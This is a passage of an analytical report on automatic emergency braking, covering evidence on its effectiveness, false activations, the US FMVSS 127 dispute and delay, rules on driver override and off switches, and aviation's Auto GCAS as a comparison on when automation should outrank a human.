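The 9% reduction that PARTS found in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists also covers crashes with people on scooters and in wheelchairs. It is PARTS's first statistically significant result for pedestrian AEB, but it is based on far fewer crashes than the rear-end result. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 4,173 of these crashes, while cars with ordinary AEB had 115,223 rear-end crashes. The true effect could plausibly be as small as 4% or as large as 13%.

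Several factors probably make the effect so much smaller than for rear-end crashes. A pedestrian can step into the road less than a second before impact, while a car in a queue has usually been in view for some time. Pedestrians also reflect radar weakly and have no tail lights. Some older systems in the data may have been barely able to recognise cyclists.

Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, got a larger estimate in 2022 from nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. Cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians 27% less often than cars without it, but Cicchino found no difference on dark roads without street lighting. The sample was much smaller than PARTS's and did not include cyclists, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

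PARTS also checked whether the effect on pedestrian crashes depended on light, weather or other conditions and found no significant differences, but its data included too few crashes to conclude that the systems work equally well at night. Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, where Cicchino's result suggests that AEB helps least.

### Better results on the test track

The newest cars in the PARTS data are from model year 2023, and many of their systems only had to meet the low standard in the carmakers' voluntary commitment. According to IIHS, which brokered the agreement with NHTSA, a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed either by 10 mph in a single test or by 5 mph in each of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. A car could therefore count as having AEB even if it hit a stationary vehicle in both tests.

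The twenty carmakers had until 2023 to equip vehicles up to 8,500 pounds with AEB and until 2026 to equip those up to 10,000 pounds. Only five of them make the heavier vehicles for the American market, and Stellantis was the last to finish. The 95% target applied to a company's whole range, with no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a company could have met it while leaving many of its large pickups without AEB.

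IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024, with higher speeds and two more targets, a motorcycle and a semitrailer. The share of cars that avoided hitting a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for model year 2024, according to NHTSA's (2024) response to carmakers' objections to the new federal standard.

That is a large change for one year, but it probably overstates the improvement in safety. A car that used to hit the target at 5 km/h and now stops just short of it has gone from failing to passing, although the difference would be small with real cars. Manufacturers also know exactly what the test involves and can tune their systems for it.

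Results at 70 km/h don't reliably predict performance at 100 km/h, the top speed in the federal tests, because the stopping distance roughly doubles. In November 2026, NHTSA reported preliminary tests in which model year 2025 vehicles still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gave no pass rates, so it is unclear how many vehicles failed or how hard they hit.

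### What complaints show about false braking

Track tests and police reports contain little information about false activations. Most of the public evidence comes from drivers who complain to NHTSA, which can open an investigation and, if it finds a safety defect, require a recall.

The best-known case involves Tesla, which is not a member of PARTS. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after receiving about 300 reports of Model 3 and Model Y cars slowing down unexpectedly. The reports typically involved driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, so AEB may not have caused the braking. Drivers can find it hard to tell which system is braking.

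According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It closed its investigation in July 2026, citing this decline and the low hazard it had found. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the braking had not shortened the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision.

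The decline is hard to interpret. The 300 reports were the total when the investigation opened, while the later figures cover single years or part of one, so their ratio is not a rate of improvement. Reports can also increase after press coverage and fall as owners get used to the behaviour or stop expecting a response. But a fall from 45 to 19 to three is steep enough that the braking itself probably became rarer or milder.

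Complaint counts are even less useful for estimating how often cars brake for nothing. The 45 reports in 2024 amount to one for about every 15,000 cars under investigation. There would have been about 4,500 incidents if one affected driver in a hundred complained, and 45,000 if one in a thousand did. Nobody knows what proportion complained or how far the cars drove. Some drivers will also have reported justified braking because they never noticed the hazard.

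Complaints are better for finding problems than for measuring them. A cluster of similar reports about one model is a good reason to examine its software, and the details can show whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA closed the Tesla case based on how dangerous it judged the braking to be, so the braking could still have been unnecessary every time.

Other makers have had similar problems. NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda's emergency braking in the same month as the Tesla case, and in 2024 widened it to about 3 million Accords and CR-Vs. Some of the Honda complaints did involve collisions and injuries. NHTSA also notes that several manufacturers have issued recalls because false activations could lead to rear-end collisions.

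### The dispute over "no contact"

The new federal standard, FMVSS 127, made false activations a central issue between NHTSA and the carmakers. To pass its track tests, a car must not touch the pedestrian dummy or the other vehicle. The tests with another vehicle run at speeds of up to 100 km/h. After NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, petitioned for changes and objected to its ban on a dedicated off switch.

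Their first complaint was that cars could not reliably pass. The Alliance pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 tests had avoided contact at least once at every speed in every scenario, and even it sometimes failed the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the vehicle cost less than the average new car and had not been designed to meet the standard. The vehicle hit the target in three of the five tests with a braking car ahead, each time at about 5 km/h or less.

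The Alliance also cited NHTSA research on three vehicles travelling at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the moment braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² but starts 0.15 seconds too late, it covers an extra 1.7 metres and hits a stationary obstacle at about 19 km/h. To avoid contact every time, the manufacturer has to set the system to brake earlier than an average run requires. The petitioners wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused.

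The carmakers' second argument is that, because they need this margin, the standard will cause more false activations. At high speed, AEB already has to brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. Toyota argued that the standard would force it to brake earlier still, when there is no way to tell what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who may stop or step back before a collision.

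The Alliance supported its case with a simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. In one version of the test, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. The Alliance argued that a human driver behind could not react that quickly and would probably hit the braking car.

The 0.35-second limit is plausible for the automatic system. The earlier simplified calculation for the hidden child left just under 0.9 seconds with ideal brakes, and weaker brakes and the time needed to build up pressure would use up much of that. But 0.35 seconds is the wrong limit for the driver behind, who has extra time because of the gap between the two cars. If both cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, a driver following two seconds behind has two seconds to react. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in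 front, whether a person or a computer applied its brakes.

The simulation also covers only what happens after a car brakes, so it can't show how often cars brake for nothing. NHTSA made this point in its reply and added that no petitioner had provided data showing that false activations would increase. It also argued that requiring AEB on all new cars would add very little harm of this kind, because most already had it.

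NHTSA acknowledged that it also lacked the information to estimate how often false activations happen, and in its economic analysis it assumed that the rate would stay the same. It argued that this assumption was unlikely to change the conclusion, because the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs. At the lower ratio, extra false activations would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded the remaining benefits.

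This is a strong argument for having a standard but a weaker one for requiring no contact. Volkswagen and Toyota proposed allowing impacts at up to 10 km/h, not dropping AEB, so the relevant comparison is between a standard that allows those impacts and one that requires no contact.

NHTSA estimated that allowing these impacts in the pedestrian tests would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries, 31 more moderate injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the standard's benefits from pedestrian AEB. For pedestrians, the no-contact rule would be a mistake if the additional false activations it caused did more than about $179 million of harm, which is much less than the harm needed to cancel 94% of all the benefits.

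Even so, the carmakers' proposal would do little to prevent false activations. A car allowed to hit a stationary obstacle at 10 km/h can start braking only about half a metre later than one that must stop completely. At 100 km/h, that gives the system less than 0.02 extra seconds to decide. The allowance would still help cars that narrowly fail the tests.

Lowering the top test speed, which the Alliance also requested, would make a bigger difference. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start 1.74 seconds before impact at 100 km/h, but only 1.22 seconds before at 70 km/h. That extra half second could give the system time to detect whether the driver is going to steer. NHTSA refused because several vehicles had already avoided contact in most of its tests, including the fastest ones. Those tests didn't measure how often the same cars brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

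FMVSS 127 includes the two false-activation tests described earlier, with the steel plate and the parked cars. NHTSA chose them because they are common situations that cause known engineering problems, and it accepts that they are not comprehensive. The tests can detect a system that always brakes for a steel plate, but a system that brakes for a shadow once every 10,000 km would be braking far too often and could still pass both.

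NHTSA deals with other false activations through investigations and recalls. The Alliance thought it unfair to punish carmakers for a side effect of meeting the standard. It compared false activations to the injuries caused by early airbags, which the rules required to inflate with great force. NHTSA replied that the standard does not require any car to brake for nothing, and said a better comparison was with airbag inflators that burst because of engineering failures.

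Which comparison is right depends on whether manufacturers can improve the sensors and software. Simply making an existing system more sensitive would cause the extra false activations that the Alliance fears. A better model can avoid this trade-off, as Li Auto's did in simulation, but nobody has shown that every carmaker could do the same by 2029.

### The proposed delay

By 2026, NHTSA had become less confident about that date. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, says that a court challenge to the standard was put on hold and that the government told the court in March it was preparing a two-year extension. NHTSA announced the proposal on 24 November.

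Under the proposal, large carmakers would have until September 2031 to comply instead of September 2029, and small manufacturers until September 2032. It would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car can detect faults in its own AEB. The proposal is not final, so the 2029 deadline still applies.

NHTSA is asking for comments and performance data on false activations, the dangers of unexpected braking and whether the standard is practicable. Much of this evidence was missing in 2024, when NHTSA rejected the carmakers' warnings as speculative. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The public has 60 days to respond once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the responses could lead NHTSA to change the requirements as well as the deadline.

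*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and warns against weakening the standard. Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, points out that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase also finds it odd that the government is delaying this standard while speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

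A car can have AEB and still fail the new tests, so the 90% figure does not show that carmakers could meet the original deadline. NHTSA's results for model year 2025 are more relevant, but without pass rates they don't show whether most cars narrowly miss the standard or fall far short of it. The case for delay would be stronger if NHTSA published those results along with how often the same cars brake unnecessarily on the road.

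Delay would also mean fewer lives saved. Chase cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save hundreds of lives a year, though the benefit would build up gradually as new cars replaced old ones. Cars built during the two extra years would never have to meet the standard, and many of them will still be on the road in the 2040s.

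## Should a driver be able to stop the braking or switch it off?

American carmakers can still sell cars with a switch that turns AEB off, but FMVSS 127 will ban that switch when it takes effect. The UN regulations that apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries allow a switch under certain conditions. They also require carmakers to let the driver interrupt the braking, which the American standard does not mention.

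Switching AEB off is riskier than interrupting it, because the driver loses protection against hazards that nobody could have expected. A driver who interrupts the braking is usually looking at the road, but has to react quickly, because braking at 8 m/s² stops a car from 50 km/h in 1.7 seconds.

### How the car detects an override

The software cannot observe what the driver intends, so it has to infer this from the pedals, the steering wheel and the indicators. The 2020 text of UN Regulation 152 lets the driver interrupt the braking with any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency. Examples include operating the indicator and kick-down, which means pressing the accelerator to the floor. The carmaker decides which actions count and gives a list to the organisation that tests the car, so the same pedal movement might cancel the braking in one car but not in another.

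A foot resting steadily on the accelerator is weak evidence that the driver wants to override the braking, because most drivers have one there while cruising, including those looking at their phones. A sudden push to the floor after the brakes come on is better evidence, because the driver is reacting to the braking. The carmaker has to set a threshold between the two, high enough that a twitch of the foot doesn't cancel braking the driver needs, but low enough that a driver who correctly recognises a false activation can override it quickly.

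Steering is more complicated because it competes with braking for the tyres' grip. If the tyres can produce 9 m/s² in total and the car is braking at 8 m/s², only about 4.1 m/s² is left for moving sideways, since the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle (8² + 4.1² ≈ 9²). In the earlier example, a driver at 100 km/h starts to swerve 0.77 seconds before impact and, without braking, just misses the obstacle. If AEB keeps braking fully, the car takes slightly longer to get there but moves only 1.6 of the necessary 1.8 metres sideways, so it clips the obstacle.

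At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives the opposite result, because braking slows the car so much that it has time to move 2.8 metres sideways. Releasing the brakes whenever the driver swerves could therefore help on a motorway but do harm in town.

Some of the delay in an override occurs because the software takes time to recognise what the driver is doing. *Analyzing the override strategy for collision avoidance functions*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, used clustering, which groups similar recordings of driver behaviour, to develop a faster method. It cancelled unwanted braking an average of 0.5 seconds sooner. A car braking at 8 m/s² loses 14 km/h in that time, so the gain could matter to whoever is following. But clustering doesn't show what each driver intended, so somebody would still have to check that the faster method does not also cancel braking that drivers needed.

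### Pressing the wrong pedal

A driver who presses the accelerator while meaning to brake will feel that the car isn't slowing down and may press harder. The software may be unable to distinguish this from a deliberate kick-down. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*, older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal.

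The UN has responded with a separate regulation for systems that detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent sudden acceleration. These systems treat a hard press of the accelerator near an obstacle as a probable mistake, while Regulation 152 treats it as a sign that the driver understands the situation. When Japan argued for rules on pedal errors, Sweden's representative asked whether the AEB regulations could cover such errors, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

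The share of hard accelerator presses that are mistakes depends partly on how often AEB brakes when it shouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AEB activates 900 times in real emergencies and 100 times for nothing. Drivers floor the accelerator deliberately in 30 of the false activations and by mistake in nine of the emergencies, so nine of the 39 hard presses, or 23%, are mistakes. If better software cuts the false activations to 10 and drivers behave as before, there will be three deliberate presses and nine mistaken ones, raising the share of mistakes to 75%. The case for letting a hard press override the braking therefore weakens as false activations become rarer.

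### What the rules require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) *Regulation No 131* (2014) covers emergency braking in trucks and buses. Like Regulation 152, it requires the manufacturer to let the driver interrupt emergency braking. Neither regulation requires an off switch, but both set conditions for vehicles that have one, and the conditions for cars are stricter.

| | Regulation 131, trucks and buses (2014 text) | Regulation 152, cars and vans (2020 text) | FMVSS 127, US light vehicles |
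|---|---|---|---|
| Must the driver be able to interrupt the braking? | Yes | Yes | No provision |
| May the vehicle have an off switch? | Yes | Yes | No, with exceptions |
| Actions needed to switch off | No minimum | At least two | Not applicable |
| Top speed for switching off | No limit | 10 km/h | Not applicable |
| Does AEB come back on at the next start? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except after some off-road driving |

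The text of FMVSS 127 in the eCFR contains no requirement about whether a driver can interrupt automatic braking, and its tests do not check this. In the tests with another vehicle, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, and steers as little as possible. A car could pass whether it ignored the accelerator completely during emergency braking or cancelled the braking whenever the driver floored the pedal.

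FMVSS 127 forbids any "control" that puts AEB into a mode in which it no longer meets the performance requirements. This probably doesn't rule out an accelerator that cancels the braking, although a very literal reading might. A brief interruption is hardly a mode, and NHTSA describes the ban as covering controls whose only function is to deactivate AEB. American carmakers can therefore let drivers interrupt the braking, but the standard doesn't require them to.

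The ban on switching AEB off has several exceptions. Police cars may have a secure switch, because officers sometimes ram a suspect's vehicle or drive in tight convoys. Carmakers may let AEB turn off in tow mode, in low-range four-wheel drive, or when the driver activates another system that interferes with it. A car towing a trailer without brakes can jackknife during emergency braking, so NHTSA expects the car to detect the trailer and disable AEB automatically. A car that detects a fault in its AEB may limit or disable it, as long as it shows a warning light.

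The standard bans a switch that turns off only AEB, but it leaves a loophole. Many cars have a button that turns off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, and NHTSA lets carmakers decide whether that button also turns off AEB. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that a driver who wanted only AEB off might then have to turn off both. NHTSA replied that the choice belongs to the manufacturer and that AEB will come back on the next time the car starts.

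### The carmakers' case for a switch

In their petitions against the standard, the Alliance and Volkswagen listed situations in which a driver might reasonably want AEB off, including driving off-road, on a racetrack or in a parade, driving a support car at a cycling race, and carrying kayaks or ski racks that stick out over the windscreen. Hyundai had said in earlier comments that a switch would also help in situations nobody has thought of yet.

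Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A car in a parade usually moves at walking pace, and FMVSS 127 requires AEB to work only above 10 km/h, so carmakers could leave it inactive below that speed. A kayak on the roof stays at the same distance from the sensors, so software that measures its closing speed correctly will not predict a collision. The kayak could still block the camera, but then the system may detect the obstruction and shut itself down.

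The dispute over off-road driving is mostly about wording. The Alliance pointed out that many electric and all-wheel-drive cars have no low-range setting and so might not qualify for the low-range exception. NHTSA replied that the exception for interfering systems is broad enough to cover them.

The petitioners also mentioned roads where infrastructure causes false activations, which the exceptions cover less well. A car might brake for the same harmless bridge every morning, for example. NHTSA's answer to false activations is better engineering, which is the right long-term solution but does not help a driver who has to pass the bridge again tomorrow. Being able to interrupt the braking would help, but FMVSS 127 does not guarantee it.

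Carmakers also argued that people will resent a system they can't turn off. The National Automobile Dealers Association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. NHTSA called this dissatisfaction theoretical and said AEB had been on sale too long for the standard to cause problems with acceptance. But MEMA, a trade group for parts suppliers, noted that drivers can disable AEB in many existing cars. Their acceptance of those systems may not extend to one they can't turn off.

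A frustrated owner may also find a worse way to disable AEB. Federal law prohibits manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but it does not prohibit owners from doing so. NHTSA relied on this when it said emergency services could modify their own vehicles. An owner who covers a sensor will see a warning light but may have no AEB until the cover comes off. An off switch that turns AEB back on at every start would be safer than a covered sensor, though nobody knows how many owners would cover one.

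Several American cities and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety supported the ban because they expected a switch to reduce the benefits of AEB. If NHTSA allowed a switch anyway, Advocates wanted it to take several deliberate steps and work only while the car is stationary, with AEB coming back on at the next start. Apart from the requirement to be stationary, these conditions are close to those in Regulation 152. Advocates also wanted the car to record any deactivation, which would help show whether switches do much harm.

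### Volkswagen's data

The main evidence on that question comes from Volkswagen, which gave NHTSA data on more than 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars in Europe that comply with Regulation 152. Drivers switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars. Volkswagen and the Alliance said this indicated that drivers had switched it off on less than 0.005% of trips.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Drivers switched AEB off more than ten times in 0.2% of the 30,000 cars, which is 60 cars. Counting only ten switch-offs for each gives 600, or 0.005% of 12 million trips, which is too low even for those cars. The calculation also leaves out the other 29,940 cars, whose drivers could each have switched AEB off up to ten times.

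If drivers switched AEB off on ten separate trips in each of those other cars, and on every trip in the 60, they would have made about 323,000 trips without AEB, or 2.7% of the total, assuming an average of 400 trips per car. The true share could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0.005% to 2.7%, based on the figures in the petition. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since it is unlikely that every driver used the switch ten times, but the published numbers are not detailed enough to establish this. Volkswagen may have more detailed counts.

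Even 2.7% would be a fairly small loss. NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year. If trips without AEB are as dangerous as other trips, a switch would reduce that number by about ten a year at the top of the range and by one every 55 years at the bottom. Trips without AEB could be more dangerous, because some drivers turn it off before driving unusually fast, or less dangerous, because others turn it off to go through a car wash.

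NHTSA rejected the data because roads and driving habits in the United States differ from those in Europe, and the petitioners had not shown that American drivers would behave the same way. This is a fair objection, but NHTSA gave no American figures of its own.

Differences between the braking rules are another reason to doubt the comparison. The 2020 text of Regulation 152 allows a passenger car that starts at 60 km/h to hit a stationary vehicle at 35 km/h, whereas FMVSS 127 allows no contact. If American cars have to brake earlier and this causes more false activations, as the carmakers predict, their drivers will have more reason to use a switch. Volkswagen's data would then underestimate how often Americans would turn AEB off and how much they would need to.

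Low use doesn't show whether drivers should have the switch, because a rarely used switch does little harm but few drivers would miss it. It would be more useful to know why drivers turned AEB off and how many did so after it had braked unnecessarily. Carmakers could find this out in the United States before the ban takes effect, since many cars there already have a switch.

### Proposals to change Regulation 152

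In countries that use the UN rules, the recent debate has been about unwanted braking. In September 2025, France presented a paper on false activations and driver intervention, UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), to the UN working party on automated vehicles. (AEBS is the UN's abbreviation for AEB.) The French representative cited lessons from a fatal crash in Paris and said the country's market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports.

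The international carmakers' organisation, OICA, replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. It also said the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause. The speed is a good reason not to rely on that crash as evidence, but it does not explain the hundreds of other reports. Pressing the accelerator works only if drivers know about it and can do it in time, and it is not an obvious response when the car has just braked hard for no visible reason.

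The working party agreed to hold a workshop on the available data in January 2026. France's summary of the meeting, UNECE's *GRVA Meeting on Information Sharing to Improve AEBS Reliability* (2026), is dated 16 January. On 22 January, Germany and Japan submitted UNECE's *AEBS* (2026), which proposes an informal group to revise Regulation 152, and the working party approved it. The approval starts work on a revision but does not change when a driver can interrupt the braking.

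The new group could also address the conflict over pedal errors. In UNECE's *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), Germany had already suggested studying AEB together with pedal errors, as well as the detection of pedestrians at night.

Regulation 152 already requires two deliberate actions to turn AEB off directly, but one press of a button might be enough in a car where turning off stability control also disables AEB. UNECE's *UN R152* (2026), a separate proposal from April, would require at least two actions in that case as well. This would narrow a loophole that the American standard leaves open.

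The proposal applies to the original version of Regulation 152 and its first major revision, and UNECE lists it as under formal review. In January, the working party had also submitted a related text, covering the second major revision, for a vote in June 2026. Neither text would remove the switch or affect the driver's ability to interrupt the braking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human override a general principle. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and intervene or stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The system should then halt in a safe state.

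This is easier to apply to some systems than to others. Job applications can wait if someone stops the program that screens them. But a car keeps moving towards whatever AEB has detected after the driver stops the system, so halting the software may not leave the car in a safe state.

AEB that relies on a learned model could count as high-risk under the Act, because it is a safety component of a product that needs independent approval. But Article 14 does not apply to it directly, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Act does require the European Commission to take the principles for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. The Act treats aircraft and trains similarly.

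Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from August 2026 to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to those in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. These dates matter little for AEB, because carmakers would have to follow Article 14's principles only if a vehicle rule included them.

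European vehicle law already includes much of what Article 14 requires. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires carmakers to let drivers override AEB, to let them switch it off only through a sequence of actions, and to have it come back on at the next start. Beyond this, Article 14 requires that the person in charge can understand what the system can and cannot do, which could matter here. Regulation 152 requires carmakers to tell the testing organisation which actions will interrupt the braking, but its section on interruption does not require them to tell the driver.

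## When should the machine's command outrank the person's?

The UN rules require carmakers to let a driver interrupt emergency braking. Two aviation systems, neither of which contains a learned model, leave the person less freedom. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, and for a few seconds the pilot cannot roll or turn the aircraft against it. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners usually leaves the flying to the pilots, but its instructions to climb or descend outrank those of an air traffic controller.

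### Pulling up at the last moment

Auto GCAS exists to prevent controlled flight into terrain, or flying a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a tight turn. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that such crashes accounted for a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years.

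The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and then pulled up at 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity). It uses the aircraft's GPS position to scan a stored terrain map, usually in a fan shape ahead of the nose. It divides the fan into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to build a side profile of the ground ahead. If the predicted path touches this profile, the flight controls carry out the maneuver and then return control to the pilot.

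The software compares the terrain with the aircraft's recovery path rather than its present path. A pilot diving at a ground target is always on course to hit the ground, so a system that reacted to the present path would interrupt every attack.

The height needed to recover depends heavily on the dive. Suppose an aircraft with level wings dives at a steady speed *v*, at an angle γ below the horizontal, and pulls *n* g. Its path bends upwards at *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*v* radians per second while it sinks at *v* sin γ. Combining the two gives the height it loses before it is flying level:

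height lost = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)].

The table uses 250 m/s (900 km/h) and 5 g, and ignores the time needed to roll upright and build up the pull.

| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Time to impact when recovery must start | Extra height lost if recovery starts 0.3 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 54 m | 0.8 s | 19 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 1.7 s | 38 m |
| 45° | 450 m | 2.5 s | 53 m |
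| 60° | 750 m | 3.5 s | 65 m |

A fixed minimum altitude of 300 metres would be more than enough in the 30° dive but fatal in the 60° one, so Auto GCAS uses time instead.

Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the team chose that time after test pilots dived at the ground from many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the team set the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare, which is too late for a pilot to react but early enough for a computer. Both figures probably mean the time left before the recovery has to start, because in the 30° dive an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact could no longer be saved at 5 g.

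### Why preventing collisions comes last

Before Auto GCAS, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16, but according to Burns, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and pull up, so pilots who were flying low on purpose got many warnings they did not need. They learned to ignore the systems or switched them off. Pilots who were disoriented or unconscious often could not respond. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training did not prevent these crashes either, and that experienced pilots were no less likely to have them.

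The developers of Auto GCAS set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. So the system has to stay inactive when a recovery might cause an accident or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, even if this means missing a real emergency.

In Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, harm includes making the aircraft uncontrollable or exceeding what it or the pilot can withstand. Interference includes disrupting low flying, air combat or close formation, where a sudden pull-up could itself cause a collision. The software also has to detect when its data are unreliable. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, the system disables itself when it cannot verify its orientation sensors, because a wrong reading of which way is up could make it pull the aircraft into the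 ground.

Ranking crash prevention last can save more lives, even though it is the system's whole purpose. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Suppose a more sensitive version could prevent all of them, but its unnecessary pull-ups led one pilot in ten to switch it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the rest, the more sensitive version would prevent only 90%.

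The strength of the pull-up matters for the same reason. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, point out that a weak intervention can seem unnecessary to a pilot who could have pulled harder. Their standard is a "timely and aggressive" pull-up, in which the aircraft pulls as hard as its limits allow and descends just to a set safety margin above the ground. A harder pull lets the system wait longer, just as better brakes would let a car brake later.

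### What the pilot can still do

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the team that tested Auto GCAS on an experimental F-16 at first let them override it at any time. Further testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed the team's view. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes team member Mark Skoog as saying that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude because of a 0.3-second override. The table gives a loss of 65 metres (about 210 feet) in a 60° dive if the override only delays the recovery. The loss could be greater if the pilot also steepens the dive by pushing the wrong way.

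The team settled on a partial override. During the recovery, the pilot cannot roll or yaw the aircraft but can pull up harder, within the aircraft's aerodynamic limits. The pilot can also cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing with 19 pounds of force. These details come from the test programme and may differ on current aircraft, but Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that the operational system has a pilot override.

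Pulling harder on the stick is the safest input to allow, because it helps once the wings are level. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g, more than the automatic recovery would have. Rolling is more dangerous. In June 2020, a disoriented F-22 pilot in Alaska rolled to 135 degrees, three quarters of the way to upside down, as the nose dropped. At that angle, pulling back brings the nose closer to the ground. The force needed to cancel the recovery, like the accelerator threshold in a car, is meant to prevent a confused twitch from overriding the machine.

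Pilots sometimes cannot make a decision because they are unconscious. A student in Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the F-16 began to fall. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, repeatedly told the student over the radio to recover. The student had less than four seconds to live when Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. According to research cited by Altunkaya and Ozkol, such a blackout incapacitates a pilot for a total of 28 seconds.

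### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, the highest published count for the F-16. AFRL reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in 2021, and its undated page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts probably differ because the organisations last updated them at different times.

These numbers are more reliable than most counts of prevented accidents because the system waits so long to intervene. An unconscious pilot a fraction of a second from the point of no return would almost certainly have crashed without it. The FAA VAIL Project also says that F-16s with the system had no crashes of this kind in more than eight years.

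The number of saves is less certain for the F-22, which uses a minimum altitude the pilot sets instead of a terrain map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three events that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only the one in Alaska. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard an alert and recovered without the automatic pull-up.

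In the other, an F-22 was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 mph when the system took over 4,520 feet above the Pacific. The jet came within 1,730 feet of the water. At that rate of descent, it would still have missed the water if the system had activated roughly 2.2 seconds later. Test pilots wanted to pull up with 1.5 seconds left, so the pilot might have noticed in time. Activating earlier gives more protection but makes it harder to tell whether the pilot needed it.

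Other forces are now adopting similar systems. The US Navy told Congress that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that installation will now begin. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes a related Navy system for older Hornets as ready for use. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s.

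### Weighing the risk removed against the risk added

Small civil aircraft also fly into the ground, but their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, and their pilots have not agreed to the risks that military pilots accept. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to certify the system for these aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study, but its conclusions are not FAA policy.

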